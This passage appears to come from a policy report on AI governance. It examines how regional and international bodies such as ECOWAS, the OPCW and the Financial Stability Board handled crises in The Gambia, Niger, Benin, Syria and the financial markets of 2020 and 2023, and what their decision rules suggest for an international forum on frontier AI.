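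The monitors' work depended on Russia's consent and ended when Russia withdrew it. The Moscow Mechanism has outlasted them because a group of states can start an inquiry over Russia's objection, and its experts can interview witnesses in Ukraine. That makes fact-finding a task worth considering for an AI forum, although the experts cannot inspect places that Russia closes to them.

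## ECOWAS in The Gambia, Niger and Benin

In Yugoslavia, Libya, South-East Asia and Ukraine, regional bodies lost control of the response to stronger states or kept only part of it. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has a better record. In January 2017 it forced out a president of The Gambia who had lost an election. It later threatened to invade Niger but did not. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso subsequently left, reducing its membership from fifteen to twelve. In December 2025 it helped to defeat a coup in Benin.

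### Intervention by a two-thirds vote

ECOWAS members can authorise a military intervention by majority vote, so the bloc is not strictly a consensus body. The *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention, Management, Resolution, Peace-Keeping*, signed in December 1999, gives this power to a Mediation and Security Council of nine member states. The heads of state elect seven of them for two years, and the other two seats go to the bloc's current chair and the previous one. Six members make a quorum, and decisions need the support of two-thirds of those present. Four governments could therefore send troops into another country if only six attended, while a full council would need six votes.

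The 1999 ECOWAS protocol allows intervention against the will of the target state, as Hartmann and Striebinger (2015) note in *Writing the Script*. It does not require a target state that sits on the council to abstain, but that state's single vote cannot block the decision. The council's grounds for acting include the "overthrow or attempted overthrow of a democratically elected government". A supplementary protocol of 2001 added rules on democracy and governance, but ECOWAS was still relying on the 1999 text in December 2025.

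The protocol obliges ECOWAS only to inform the UN of any military intervention, whereas Chapter VIII of the UN Charter requires UN authorisation for enforcement.

ECOWAS also has no army. Member states promise to supply standby units on request, and ECOWAS may ask them to pay for the first three months and claim the money back. This gives the few members with capable forces, above all Nigeria, a great deal of influence. A commentator in Arise News' *Omole* put Nigeria's share of the bloc's capacity at 80 per cent. That figure is a guess, but few would dispute that Nigeria is by far the largest contributor. In November 2026 ECOWAS inspected the infantry, aircraft, naval vessel and signals squadron that Nigeria had pledged to the standby force, and even there it found gaps in medical support, communications, maintenance and logistics. Senegal's army is smaller, but the country surrounds The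 Gambia except on the coast.

### Jammeh's departure from The Gambia

Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia since a coup in 1994, lost the presidential election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He congratulated Barrow the next day, then rejected the result a week later. ECOWAS sent several presidents to see him, but they failed to persuade him to leave. The African Union announced that from 19 January 2017 it would no longer recognise him as president. By that date, troops from Senegal, Nigeria, Ghana, Togo and Mali had gathered on the Senegalese side of the border, according to La Voce di New York (2017).

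On 19 January Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Dakar, Senegal's capital. Shortly afterwards the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2337, which Senegal had drafted. Senegalese-led troops crossed the border that evening, and ECOWAS then halted them so that the presidents of Guinea and Mauritania could try one last time to persuade Jammeh to step down. The head of the Gambian army had already said his men would not fight. Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January.

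ECOWAS kept control of the response in The Gambia. Its members decided that Jammeh had to leave, supplied the soldiers and led most of the negotiations, although Mauritania, which had left the bloc years earlier, also negotiated. The UN and the African Union supported terms that ECOWAS had set.

Ending the mission has taken much longer. ECOWAS (2026) reported that in late October 2026 a delegation from its parliament was still studying how the troops might hand over to Gambian forces. The troops were still there a month later, as the country prepared for a presidential election on 5 December.

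### Whether Resolution 2337 authorised force

A draft of the resolution referred to ECOWAS using "all necessary measures", the UN's customary phrase for military force. The sponsors removed the phrase at the last minute, as iNFOnews' *UN adopts resolution backing Gambia's new President Barrow* reported. The final text, the UN Security Council's *S/RES/2337 (2017)*, expressed "full support" for ECOWAS in its commitment to ensure respect for the election result "by political means first".

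Bolivia and Uruguay said at the meeting that the resolution did not authorise force, and the drafting history supports their reading. The Council had used the phrase "all necessary measures" for East Timor in 1999 and Libya in 2011, so its members knew how to authorise force, and they had just removed those words from the draft. Those who think the resolution allowed force can point to the word "first", which implies that other means might follow.

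ECOWAS had two other possible legal grounds. The first was that Barrow could invite the troops in as president. The African Union and ECOWAS both recognised him, but he had taken his oath abroad and did not yet control any territory. The second was the 1999 protocol, under which The Gambia had arguably agreed to intervention in advance. Its provision for the overthrow of an elected government does not quite fit a president who refuses to leave after an election, but the protocol also covers any other situation the council chooses. Lawyers disagree about whether a treaty signed years earlier can replace the consent of whoever holds power when the troops arrive. The question had little practical effect in The Gambia because Jammeh left without a battle, but it came up again over Niger.

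### The ultimatum to Niger

On 26 July 2023 soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and detained him. ECOWAS leaders met four days later under their new chair, President Bola Tinubu of Nigeria. They gave the junta one week to reinstate Bazoum and threatened force if it refused. They also closed their borders with Niger and suspended financial transactions, and Nigeria cut off the electricity it supplied to the country. The junta let the deadline pass. On 10 August ECOWAS ordered its standby force to deploy "to restore constitutional order in Niger" (quoted in EJIL: Talk!, an international law blog), but the force never went.

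Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military rule, opposed the plan but could not vote against it because ECOWAS had suspended them after their own coups. They declared that an attack on Niger would be an attack on them. Mali, which had offered troops for the Gambian operation in 2017, was now threatening to fight against ECOWAS. Nigeria's Senate urged Tinubu to find a political solution. Obasi writes in the International Crisis Group's *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* that Tinubu's efforts failed "amid domestic and regional divisions".

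The legal case was also weaker than in The Gambia. Just Security's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS Threat to Use Force in Niger* called an invitation from Bazoum a "rather fragile" basis for intervention, because he was in military confinement and the army appeared to support the coup. The remaining argument was that Niger had consented in advance by signing the 1999 protocol.

Blockage is the closest of the five outcomes to what happened in Niger, though it is not a neat fit because it came after the vote. ECOWAS reached a decision, but its members did not carry it out, and no outside state took charge of restoring Bazoum.

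### Three members leave

In January 2024 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. The bloc lifted most of its sanctions on Niger the following month, while Bazoum was still a prisoner. The three governments, which had formed the Alliance of Sahel States, still left on 29 January 2025. According to Olugbode (2026), in *West Africa*, the withdrawal strained cross-border trade and security cooperation.

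Sources differ on how far the failed threat caused the split. *ECOWAS, AES Commit to Cooperation and Mutual Respect Despite Split* (Ejime, 2026) recounts that the juntas accused ECOWAS of giving in to Western influence. Obasi gives a different reason, that they were resisting pressure to hold elections. An AFP report in Vanguard, *Why West African troops overturned Benin's coup but watched others succeed* (2025), suggests that isolation and "empty threats" may have made matters worse.

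ECOWAS was already pressing Mali and Burkina Faso to hold elections before the crisis in Niger, so that pressure does not explain why all three countries left together. The threat to invade Niger gave them a shared reason to leave, and they announced their exit six months later. Under majority rule, a member that cannot block a decision can still leave the organization.

The two sides are now negotiating a cooperation agreement as neighbours. Their ministers met in Dakar on 16–17 October 2026 and set up working groups to prepare it, but did not promise that the three countries would return to ECOWAS.

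### Who defeated the coup in Benin

On 7 December 2025, soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri attacked the residences of President Patrice Talon and senior officers in Cotonou, Benin's largest city, then announced on state television that they had removed Talon. But they had not captured him, and much of the army stayed loyal.

Talon's government made two requests to Nigeria, one of them in a diplomatic note from its foreign ministry. According to the Nigerian presidency's account, reported in *Democracy Survives* (Oso, Nnorom and colleagues, 2025), Benin first asked for immediate air support. It then asked for aircraft to carry out surveillance and rapid intervention under Beninese coordination, and for ground troops "strictly for missions approved by the Beninese Command authority". Tinubu sent fighter jets, which helped to drive the plotters from the television station and a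 military camp, and troops followed. Benin's foreign minister corroborated the two requests, according to African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025).

The same day, the ECOWAS Commission announced in its *Statement on the Republic of Benin* (2025) that the chair had ordered elements of the standby force to Benin after consulting the heads of state on the Mediation and Security Council. The soldiers would come from Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana. The statement gives no time for the consultation, so Nigeria's jets may already have been in action when it took place. Nigeria's Senate did not approve the deployment until 9 December, and did so without a debate, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025) reported.

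The French presidency said it had also given Benin's forces surveillance, observation and logistical support at Benin's request. According to ThePrint, French officials told reporters that they had shared intelligence with Nigeria too. allAfrica's *West Africa* reported that President Emmanuel Macron spoke to the leaders of Benin, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and that his office described him as leading a coordination drive. In BSS's *French special forces helped Benin after attempted coup* (2025), the commander of Benin's republican guard told AFP that French special forces had come from Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire, for "mopping up operations after the Beninese army had done the job". The French presidency had not mentioned these forces, and the commander had an obvious interest in giving his own men the credit.

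Control was therefore divided. Benin's government decided what the foreign troops could do, Nigeria supplied most of the outside force, and ECOWAS gave the operation a regional mandate within hours. France had a supporting role, and the available accounts do not show it setting the terms.

### Why Niger turned out differently

Agreement among its members partly explains why ECOWAS intervened in The Gambia and Benin but not in Niger. No member offered to fight for Jammeh, and none used force to oppose the rescue of Talon, but two suspended members threatened war over Niger. Much of that disagreement came from the risks of the operation, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the target's strength.

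Niger has more than a hundred times the area of The Gambia, and its army had sided with the coup. The Gambia's army stood aside, and the troops who intervened in Benin were helping a loyal army against a group of mutineers. But ECOWAS does not always send troops when the target is weak. When soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau, another small state, in November 2025, it used only diplomacy. Some observers suspected that the president had ordered that coup himself, which would have made it hard to know whom to restore.

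Distance from great-power rivalry helped in The Gambia, where no permanent member of the Security Council wanted to protect Jammeh, but it was not essential. In Benin, France openly opposed the coup, and Zenn argues in *Benin Coup Plot Tests Cross-Border Counterterrorism Readiness* that a junta might have moved towards Russia. The coup collapsed within hours, before any rival power could have done much about it.

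ECOWAS seems to need a willing regional power to use force. Senegal led the intervention in The Gambia, and Nigeria led the one in Benin. A former West African minister told AFP that the Benin intervention depended heavily on "Nigeria's willingness". Nigeria's president was also willing to use force in Niger in 2023, at least in public, but ECOWAS did not do so.

Barrow and Talon were also both free, so they could ask for help, and foreign troops had a recognised government to work with. AFP suggests that Talon's freedom was perhaps the most important factor in Benin. In Niger the coup was complete before ECOWAS met, and the one-week ultimatum gave the junta more time to prepare. An ECOWAS source told AFP that regional leaders had resolved in December 2025 not to repeat their "error in Niger". Three cases are too few to assign each factor a weight, but speed and the president's freedom explain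 the contrast between Niger and Benin better than the voting rule, which was the same in both cases.

### Control by a regional power

One objection is that Senegal and Nigeria, not ECOWAS, controlled these responses and used the bloc's name to get what they wanted. The polemical blog Grandmother Africa accused Nigeria of acting alone in Benin while "pretending to speak for an entire region". Obasi reports that some Nigerian critics thought Tinubu was helping France recover lost influence.

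This is partly true. Senegal drafted the resolution on The Gambia, its neighbour, and led the troops who entered the country. In Benin, Nigeria wanted to avoid what CFR (2025) calls "near-encirclement" by military regimes, and its jets may have flown before the other members had any say. Such interests also help determine which crises ECOWAS treats as urgent.

The charge of takeover goes too far, however. In The Gambia the troops installed the candidate whom Gambians had elected, and ECOWAS stopped their advance to let two other presidents negotiate. In Benin, Nigeria accepted that its ground troops would carry out only missions that Beninese commanders approved. The strongest evidence against this charge is Niger, where Tinubu could not turn his ultimatum into an intervention even though he chaired ECOWAS and led its most powerful member. Nigeria can probably prevent a large ECOWAS operation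 by refusing to take part, but it cannot launch one whenever it likes.

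## The chemical weapons organisation in Syria, 2013–2018

In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Thirteen days later the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a technical body based in The Hague, adopted it. This is the clearest case of ratification among the seven, and the chemicals that Syria had declared were removed under the plan. After the two powers fell out, the OPCW's members stopped relying on consensus and began to vote.

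### A body that could vote but rarely did

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare and destroy any they have. OPCW inspectors check the declarations and verify the destruction. All members (193 by 2018) belong to the Conference of the States Parties. An Executive Council of 41 elected members supervises the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat.

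Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference should decide matters of substance by consensus "as far as possible". If that fails, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours to look for agreement, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, not counting abstentions. The Executive Council needs two-thirds of all 41 members, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against.

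In the OPCW's first twenty years, members almost always settled substantive matters without a vote, according to Al-Bab (2019), a website on Middle Eastern politics. Most of the organisation's work then was checking that states destroyed the Cold War stockpiles they had declared, so members had less to disagree about.

### Four days in Geneva

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. A UN team made up mainly of OPCW inspectors confirmed the use of sarin. The Syrian government denied responsibility. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW had no authority over its weapons.

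The United States was considering air strikes. Its secretary of state, John Kerry, said publicly that Syria could avoid them by joining the Convention and giving up its weapons, but that Syria would not do so. An American official recalls in the Stanley Center's *The Right People and the Right Question* that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, replied that Russia might be able to make Syria do it. Kerry and Lavrov negotiated in Geneva for four days, finishing on 14 September. The two countries' national security councils had already been consulting on how to destroy the weapons. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up the same sort of bilateral contact for AI incidents.

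Notte, who interviewed American and Russian officials, concludes that the credible threat of force against Syria mattered most. A Russian diplomat told her that the Syrian government "had a gun to its head". She also gives weight to earlier US-Russian cooperation in dismantling Soviet weapons, and to Russia's wish to be recognised as an equal.

### Who wrote the terms

In their *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), the United States and Russia set the main deadlines and agreed to draft the OPCW's decision themselves. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted that decision, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), on 27 September, and its text is very close to the Framework's.

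| | US–Russian framework, 14 September | Executive Council decision, 27 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Information from Syria** | A full list of weapons and sites within a week | Further details within 7 days, including coordinates, and a formal declaration within 30 |
| **First inspections** | Complete by November | Start by 1 October and cover all listed sites within 30 days |
| **Production and mixing equipment** | Destruction by November | Destruction by 1 November |
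| **All remaining material and equipment** | Elimination in the first half of 2014 | The same |
| **Access** | An "immediate and unfettered" right to inspect any site | The same |
| **Delays** | Referral of non-compliance to the UN | Monthly reports, and a Council meeting within 24 hours of a reported delay |

The decision is more detailed than the framework, but the details did not necessarily come from the OPCW. Its director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, followed the Geneva talks from Beijing. In an interview, Arms Control Law's *Üzümcü* (2014), he said that the negotiators asked him whether his staff could do particular tasks, and that he first saw the framework on the day it was agreed. In a 2021 essay, Üzümcü recalled that the two powers then showed him the draft decision, which the Executive Council later adopted unanimously. He was uncomfortable with it, and would have made Syria destroy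 its weapons and then go some time without using any before it became a member with equal rights. But he wrote that the director-general "had little influence in decision-making".

The members did influence how the mission was organised. Üzümcü wanted the OPCW to run it with UN support, while several governments wanted the UN to share responsibility. They settled on a Joint Mission under a special coordinator, Sigrid Kaag, who reported to both organisations. The September decision had also left the Council to set intermediate deadlines for destruction by 15 November, the day it adopted the OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013).

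A few hours after the OPCW's September decision, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2118* (2013), which reproduced the decision in an annex and required Syria to comply with all of it. If Syria did not, the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force. But that would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

### Ships, trucks and money

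Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected from the port of Latakia. The crew of an American ship, the Cape Ray, neutralised the most dangerous of them at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. According to Notte, the United States paid most of the cost and Russia sent more than 130 armoured trucks and personnel carriers.

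The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. The framework had also called for their destruction by the end of that month, but this took longer. Almost all of them had been destroyed by the end of October, when work on destroying the production facilities had only just begun.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 did surprisingly little damage to the operation. NATO dropped the idea of guarding the Cape Ray together with Russia, which the two had discussed, but the removal of Syria's chemical weapons continued.

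### What the OPCW could do that the two powers could not

The United States and Russia already agreed on roughly how large Syria's chemical stockpile was, and they could supply most of the money and vehicles, but they did not have inspectors whom everyone would accept. Syria would hardly have let American officials into its military sites weeks after the United States had threatened to bomb it, and Western governments would probably not have taken Russia's word that the weapons were gone. The OPCW had 60 trained volunteers ready to go to Syria.

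The OPCW had established methods for counting and checking chemical weapons, which its staff adapted to the war. Where fighting kept them away from a site, they verified it remotely using GPS equipment. They also helped Syria write its very large declaration. The work was dangerous, and in May 2014 attackers ambushed an OPCW team investigating reports of chlorine attacks.

The Convention already required a country that joined late to destroy its weapons as soon as possible, and it let the Executive Council decide the order of destruction and how to verify it. The two powers could therefore base their plan on existing rules instead of negotiating a new treaty with Syria in the middle of a war. Because Syria was now a member, the OPCW could also keep asking questions after the ships had left.

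The OPCW soon had many questions for Syria. Üzümcü said in 2014 that his staff had always known Syria's first declaration could not be complete. A small Declaration Assessment Team looked for gaps and found, for example, that Syria had once produced the poison ricin. By the time Kenneth Ward, the American ambassador to the OPCW from 2015 to 2020, published *Syria, Russia, and the Global Chemical Weapons Crisis* (2021), the team had held more than 20 rounds of talks with Syria and 19 issues were still open. The 1,300 tonnes were only what Syria had declared, and the mission could not prove that it had nothing else.

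### The vetoes of 2017

Reports of chlorine attacks on rebel-held towns began in the spring of 2014, while the declared chemicals were still leaving the country. The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify the attackers.

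The joint investigators found in 2016 that Syrian forces had carried out three chlorine attacks. They blamed the Islamic State group for other chemical attacks. Russia rejected the findings against Syria, its ally, but let the investigation continue for another year. A sarin attack struck the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, and in October the investigators held Syria responsible for it. Russia vetoed three resolutions to renew the investigators' mandate, which ended in November. Russia's own proposal to renew it received only four votes.

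The 2013 agreement covered only the removal of Syria's chemical weapons, not the naming of attackers. Once investigators began to blame the Syrian government, Russia had to choose between supporting the ban on chemical weapons and supporting its ally, and the joint effort to name the attackers ended in deadlock.

### Eighty-two votes to twenty-four

In March 2018 a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The following month a chlorine attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Douma. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury poisoning, and joined ten other countries in asking for a special session of the Conference, where Russia had no veto.

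The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records five attempts on 26 and 27 June to amend the British draft, none of which won more than 23 votes. The Conference then adopted the draft by 82 votes to 24. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* gives the number of abstentions as 26, while *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on the disarmament blog The Trench, gives it as 27.

The winning side had 77 per cent of the votes cast, well over two-thirds, but its 82 states made up less than half of the membership. The opponents included India, South Africa and the Philippines as well as Russia, China, Iran and Syria.

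The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, required the Technical Secretariat to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It covered attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or thought likely and that the joint investigators had not already reported on. The Secretariat would report its results to the Executive Council and the UN secretary-general. Any other member investigating a chemical attack on its own territory could also ask for help identifying those responsible.

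### Did voting break the organisation?

Russia objected to both the decision and the way it was made. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, the Russian delegation's response to the result, Kalamanov (2018) argued that the Convention gave nobody in the OPCW the power to assign blame, and that members could add that power only by amending the treaty. He considered attribution part of the power to coerce states, which he said belonged to the Security Council alone. He also complained that some members had "imposed" the decision on the others, and warned that it threatened the Convention's existence.

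The legal argument has some basis, because the articles that the decision cites do not mention naming perpetrators. But they let the Conference decide any question within the Convention's scope and review members' compliance. It is hard to see how the Conference could review compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons without asking who had used them. Identifying an attacker may lead to a coercive measure, but it is not one itself. Russia wanted to leave the question to the UN Security Council, where, unlike in the Conference, it had a veto. It had used that veto seven months earlier to end the joint investigation.

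The complaint about the vote itself is weaker, since Russia had joined a treaty that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. But Kalamanov was right that the vote would have consequences. In October the 2019 budget, which included money for the new investigations, received 27 votes in the Executive Council, one short of two-thirds of the members. In November the full Conference had to vote on a budget for the first time, according to The Moscow Times (2018), and passed it by 99 votes to 27. The review conference that month ended without an agreed report, partly because of Syria and partly because the United States did not recognise Palestine as a state.

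Supporters of the vote reply that consensus had come to protect Syria. In 2018 War on the Rocks' *Confrontation at the OPCW* described governments' frustration that the Executive Council could not agree on Syria's responsibility, and listed an "ethos" of consensus as one of the organisation's problems. Ward argues that the OPCW "had to act or succumb to irrelevance". FDD (2021), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Russia and Syria, found that Russia had delayed the OPCW's decisions since 2017 but had not halted its work.

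The members' consensus on Syria had broken down before June 2018, so the vote that month cannot have destroyed it. The vote did spread the dispute to the budget, which members had previously agreed without voting. That was a real loss, but the OPCW still had a budget and could investigate. Russia could have blocked both the budget and the investigations under a strict consensus rule.

The new investigators reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that Syria had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. A year later the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Among the states that had opposed the 2018 decision, Botswana and the Philippines voted for the suspension, and eight others, including India and South Africa, abstained.

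The majority had taken control of the investigation, but it could not make Syria complete its declaration. Syria's government kept denying that it had used chemical weapons until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate that month, and by July 2025 they were helping the OPCW's investigators, according to FDD's *Syria Acts To Adhere to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

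## The Financial Stability Board in the market crises of 2020 and 2023

At the G7 summit in June 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly compared a proposed international forum on frontier AI to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation from Basel, Switzerland. Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. Journalists learned of the remark second-hand, through OpenAI, according to Semafor and Hemmadi (2026).

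The Financial Stability Board did not direct the response to either crisis. The US Federal Reserve supplied dollars during the market panic of March 2020, and the Swiss government decided what to do about the bank Credit Suisse in March 2023. But the Swiss had a second option because regulators from several countries had spent years preparing for a bank failure under the Board's standards.

### A board without legal power

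The G20, a group of large economies, created the Board in 2009, during the global financial crisis, to replace a smaller forum. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, among them the United States, China and Russia. International institutions such as the International Monetary Fund are also members, as are the committees that write standards for banking, insurance and securities.

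Under the charter of the Financial Stability Board (2012), the Plenary, the meeting of the full membership, makes all decisions by consensus. Larger economies have more seats but cannot use them to outvote an objector. Members promise to adopt international financial standards and to let their peers review their progress. These promises are not legally binding, because the charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Articles of Association* (2013) also let members withdraw from any decision that conflicts with their own law or policy.

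The charter mentions crises mainly as something to prepare for. The Board supports "contingency planning for cross-border crisis management", especially for the largest financial firms. It has no money to lend to a failing bank and no power to close one.

### Dollar swap lines in March 2020

As COVID-19 spread in early 2020, investors rushed to hold dollars. Many banks outside the United States borrow and lend in dollars, and they suddenly found them scarce and expensive. The Bank of Korea can create won for Korean banks but cannot create dollars. Only the Federal Reserve (the Fed) can do that, and it lends them abroad through swap lines, which work as follows:

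1. A foreign central bank receives dollars from the Fed and gives the Fed the same value of its own currency in return.
2. It lends the dollars to banks in its own country, which pledge assets as security.
3. The banks repay their central bank when the loans fall due, typically after a week or about three months.
4. The two central banks reverse the exchange at the original exchange rate, and the foreign central bank pays the Fed interest.

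If a borrowing bank fails to repay, its own central bank takes the loss, so the Fed does not have to judge the health of banks it does not supervise.

The central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area already had permanent dollar swap lines with the Federal Reserve. On Sunday 15 March 2020, they and the Fed cut the price of loans through these lines by a quarter of a percentage point (Federal Reserve, *Coordinated Central Bank Action to Enhance the Provision of U.S. Dollar Liquidity*, 2020). Four days later the Fed opened temporary lines to nine more central banks (Federal Reserve, 2020). Those of Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden could each draw up to $60 billion, and those of Denmark, Norway and New Zealand up to $30 billion each (Congressional Research Service, *COVID-19*, 2020). On 20 March the Fed and the five banks with permanent lines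 agreed to offer one-week dollar loans daily instead of weekly.

Foreign central banks' borrowing under all the swap lines peaked at about $449 billion in late May, after the dollar shortage had eased. In July the Fed extended the temporary lines to March 2021. A separate facility let foreign central banks borrow dollars against their US Treasury bonds so they would not have to sell the bonds in a falling market (RegReport's *Fed extends temporary U.S. liquidity swap lines, repo facility through March 2021* (2020)).

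The Fed chose which countries received swap lines, and membership of the Board did not determine its choice. Denmark, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden received lines although they were not members, while nine member jurisdictions, including China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, received none. All nine recipients of temporary lines had also had access to the Fed's dollars after the crisis of 2007–2009. The Fed was also protecting American interests, since a dollar shortage abroad can reduce lending to American households and businesses.

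The Board shared information among its members and encouraged them to use the flexibility in existing banking rules without weakening those rules. In November 2020 it published a review of the March turmoil. The Fed had bypassed the Board in that it acted without the Board's request, but no member had expected the Board to supply dollars.

### The plan for Credit Suisse

After the 2008 crisis, governments wanted a way to let a large bank fail without spending public money or causing a panic. The Board wrote a standard for this, the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes*, which the G20 endorsed in 2011. "Resolution" means managing a failing bank so that its essential services continue while its owners and creditors take the losses. The main tool is a "bail-in", which cancels the bank's shares and converts some of its bonds into new shares. The bondholders lose money but become the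 owners of a bank that has enough capital again.

The standard also calls for a crisis management group for each of the world's most important banks. The home regulator meets regularly in this group with regulators from the main countries where the bank operates. They agree on their roles, exchange information and prepare a resolution plan.

The crisis at Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, tested these arrangements. After years of scandals and losses at the bank, rumours about it spread on social media in October 2022, and customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, began drafting a resolution order that month and brought in the bank's crisis management group. It worked especially closely with the Bank of England and three American agencies: the Fed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).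 The SEC was invited to join the group only in November, and joining took some time because its commissioners had to approve the terms.

The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review published that October, describes the preparations for a resolution of Credit Suisse. FINMA valued the bank in November 2022 and again in March 2023, and discussed the results with the group. Some of the bonds were governed by English law, so FINMA sent its foreign colleagues English translations of the draft order to help them recognise it. The regulators cut the time they needed to carry out a resolution from between seven and ten days to five. A full bail-in would have converted more than 50 billion francs of bonds and left Credit Suisse with capital of about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, which is extremely high for a bank.

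### Five days in March 2023

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in California that month made investors nervous about weak banks everywhere. On Wednesday 15 March the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, the Saudi National Bank, said it would invest no more money, and withdrawals accelerated. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) reconstructs what followed.

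At noon that day, officials from the finance ministry, the central bank and FINMA decided to explore merging Credit Suisse with UBS, the largest Swiss bank. They wanted a solution by Sunday evening, before markets opened in Asia. On Thursday the central bank lent Credit Suisse 48 billion francs, and the government secretly adopted an emergency ordinance that allowed further loans with a state guarantee. On Friday officials told Credit Suisse's leaders that they had two options, liquidation or a takeover by UBS.

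On Saturday the authorities reached terms with UBS without directly involving Credit Suisse. By that evening FINMA had the resolution order ready to sign. Credit Suisse objected to the price of one billion francs, so on Sunday officials offered UBS a larger guarantee and UBS raised its offer to three billion. The government agreed to cover up to nine billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first five billion. It also suspended the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the merger.

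The Swiss central bank and government made 257 billion francs available, of which the central bank lent 168 billion. The loans backed by the government were repaid by the end of May, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August, so the rescue cost the federal budget nothing. But it had exposed taxpayers to the risk of losses that the Board's standard was meant to shield them from.

Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, said a resolution of Credit Suisse had been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage (Fortune, 2023). In an interview reported by The Edge Singapore, she added that Switzerland would have been the first country to wind down a global bank, and that it was "clearly not the moment for experiments". The Swiss authorities feared that imposing heavy losses on bondholders days after several American banks had failed would spread the panic.

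### The calls from Washington and London

Keller-Sutter was in close contact with the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, and the British chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, whose countries had large Credit Suisse subsidiaries (Daily Sabah). *How the Swiss ‘trinity’ forced UBS to save Credit Suisse*, a Financial Times reconstruction republished by Swissinfo, describes extreme pressure from foreign regulators to act faster and more decisively. An adviser to UBS told the newspaper that the Americans and the French were pressing the Swiss hardest.

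Keller-Sutter denied that Yellen had told her to make UBS buy Credit Suisse, but this does not rule out pressure to find some solution quickly. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the Swiss authorities had felt their foreign partners wanted a merger and expected a financial meltdown if Credit Suisse went into liquidation. This finding describes the Swiss authorities' impressions, and officials did not always keep written records of their calls with foreign counterparts.

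The Board's review suggests otherwise. The foreign regulators in the crisis management group confirmed they were ready to support a resolution and confident it could be done. A Swiss expert group later interviewed foreign authorities and private institutions, most of whom thought a resolution was much less likely to cause a global crisis than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did. The accounts could both be true if foreign governments mainly wanted certainty by Monday and cared less about how the Swiss achieved it.

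The takeover needed approval from foreign regulators, which gave other countries some say, but the Swiss negotiated the terms, changed the law and provided the public money. Foreign regulators then had to deal with the side effects of a decision they had not made. The deal wiped out 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's "additional tier 1" bonds, a type designed to absorb losses, while its shareholders still received three billion. Investors normally expect shareholders to lose everything first, and prices of similar bonds fell across Europe. The Bank of England welcomed the Swiss rescue but reminded investors that British rules followed the usual order of losses, as The TRADE's *LIVE* (2023) reported. Authorities in Hong Kong and the European Union also issued statements to reassure the market.

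Home-state control had created a problem well before that weekend. In 2017 FINMA allowed Credit Suisse's parent company to adjust its regulatory capital calculation with a "regulatory filter", which made the company look stronger than it was. Without the filter, according to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen from 10 per cent at the end of 2019 to 5 per cent in the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. The countries that hosted the bank's subsidiaries depended on the Swiss to supervise the whole group.

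### The Board reviews its own standard

The Board's October 2023 review concluded that the episode showed its framework to be sound, because it had given the Swiss an "executable alternative" to the takeover of Credit Suisse. Critics could fairly reply that a plan is of limited use if the government is too afraid to carry it out. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) pointed to the same tension in the review, since Switzerland had initially used public money to avert a panic.

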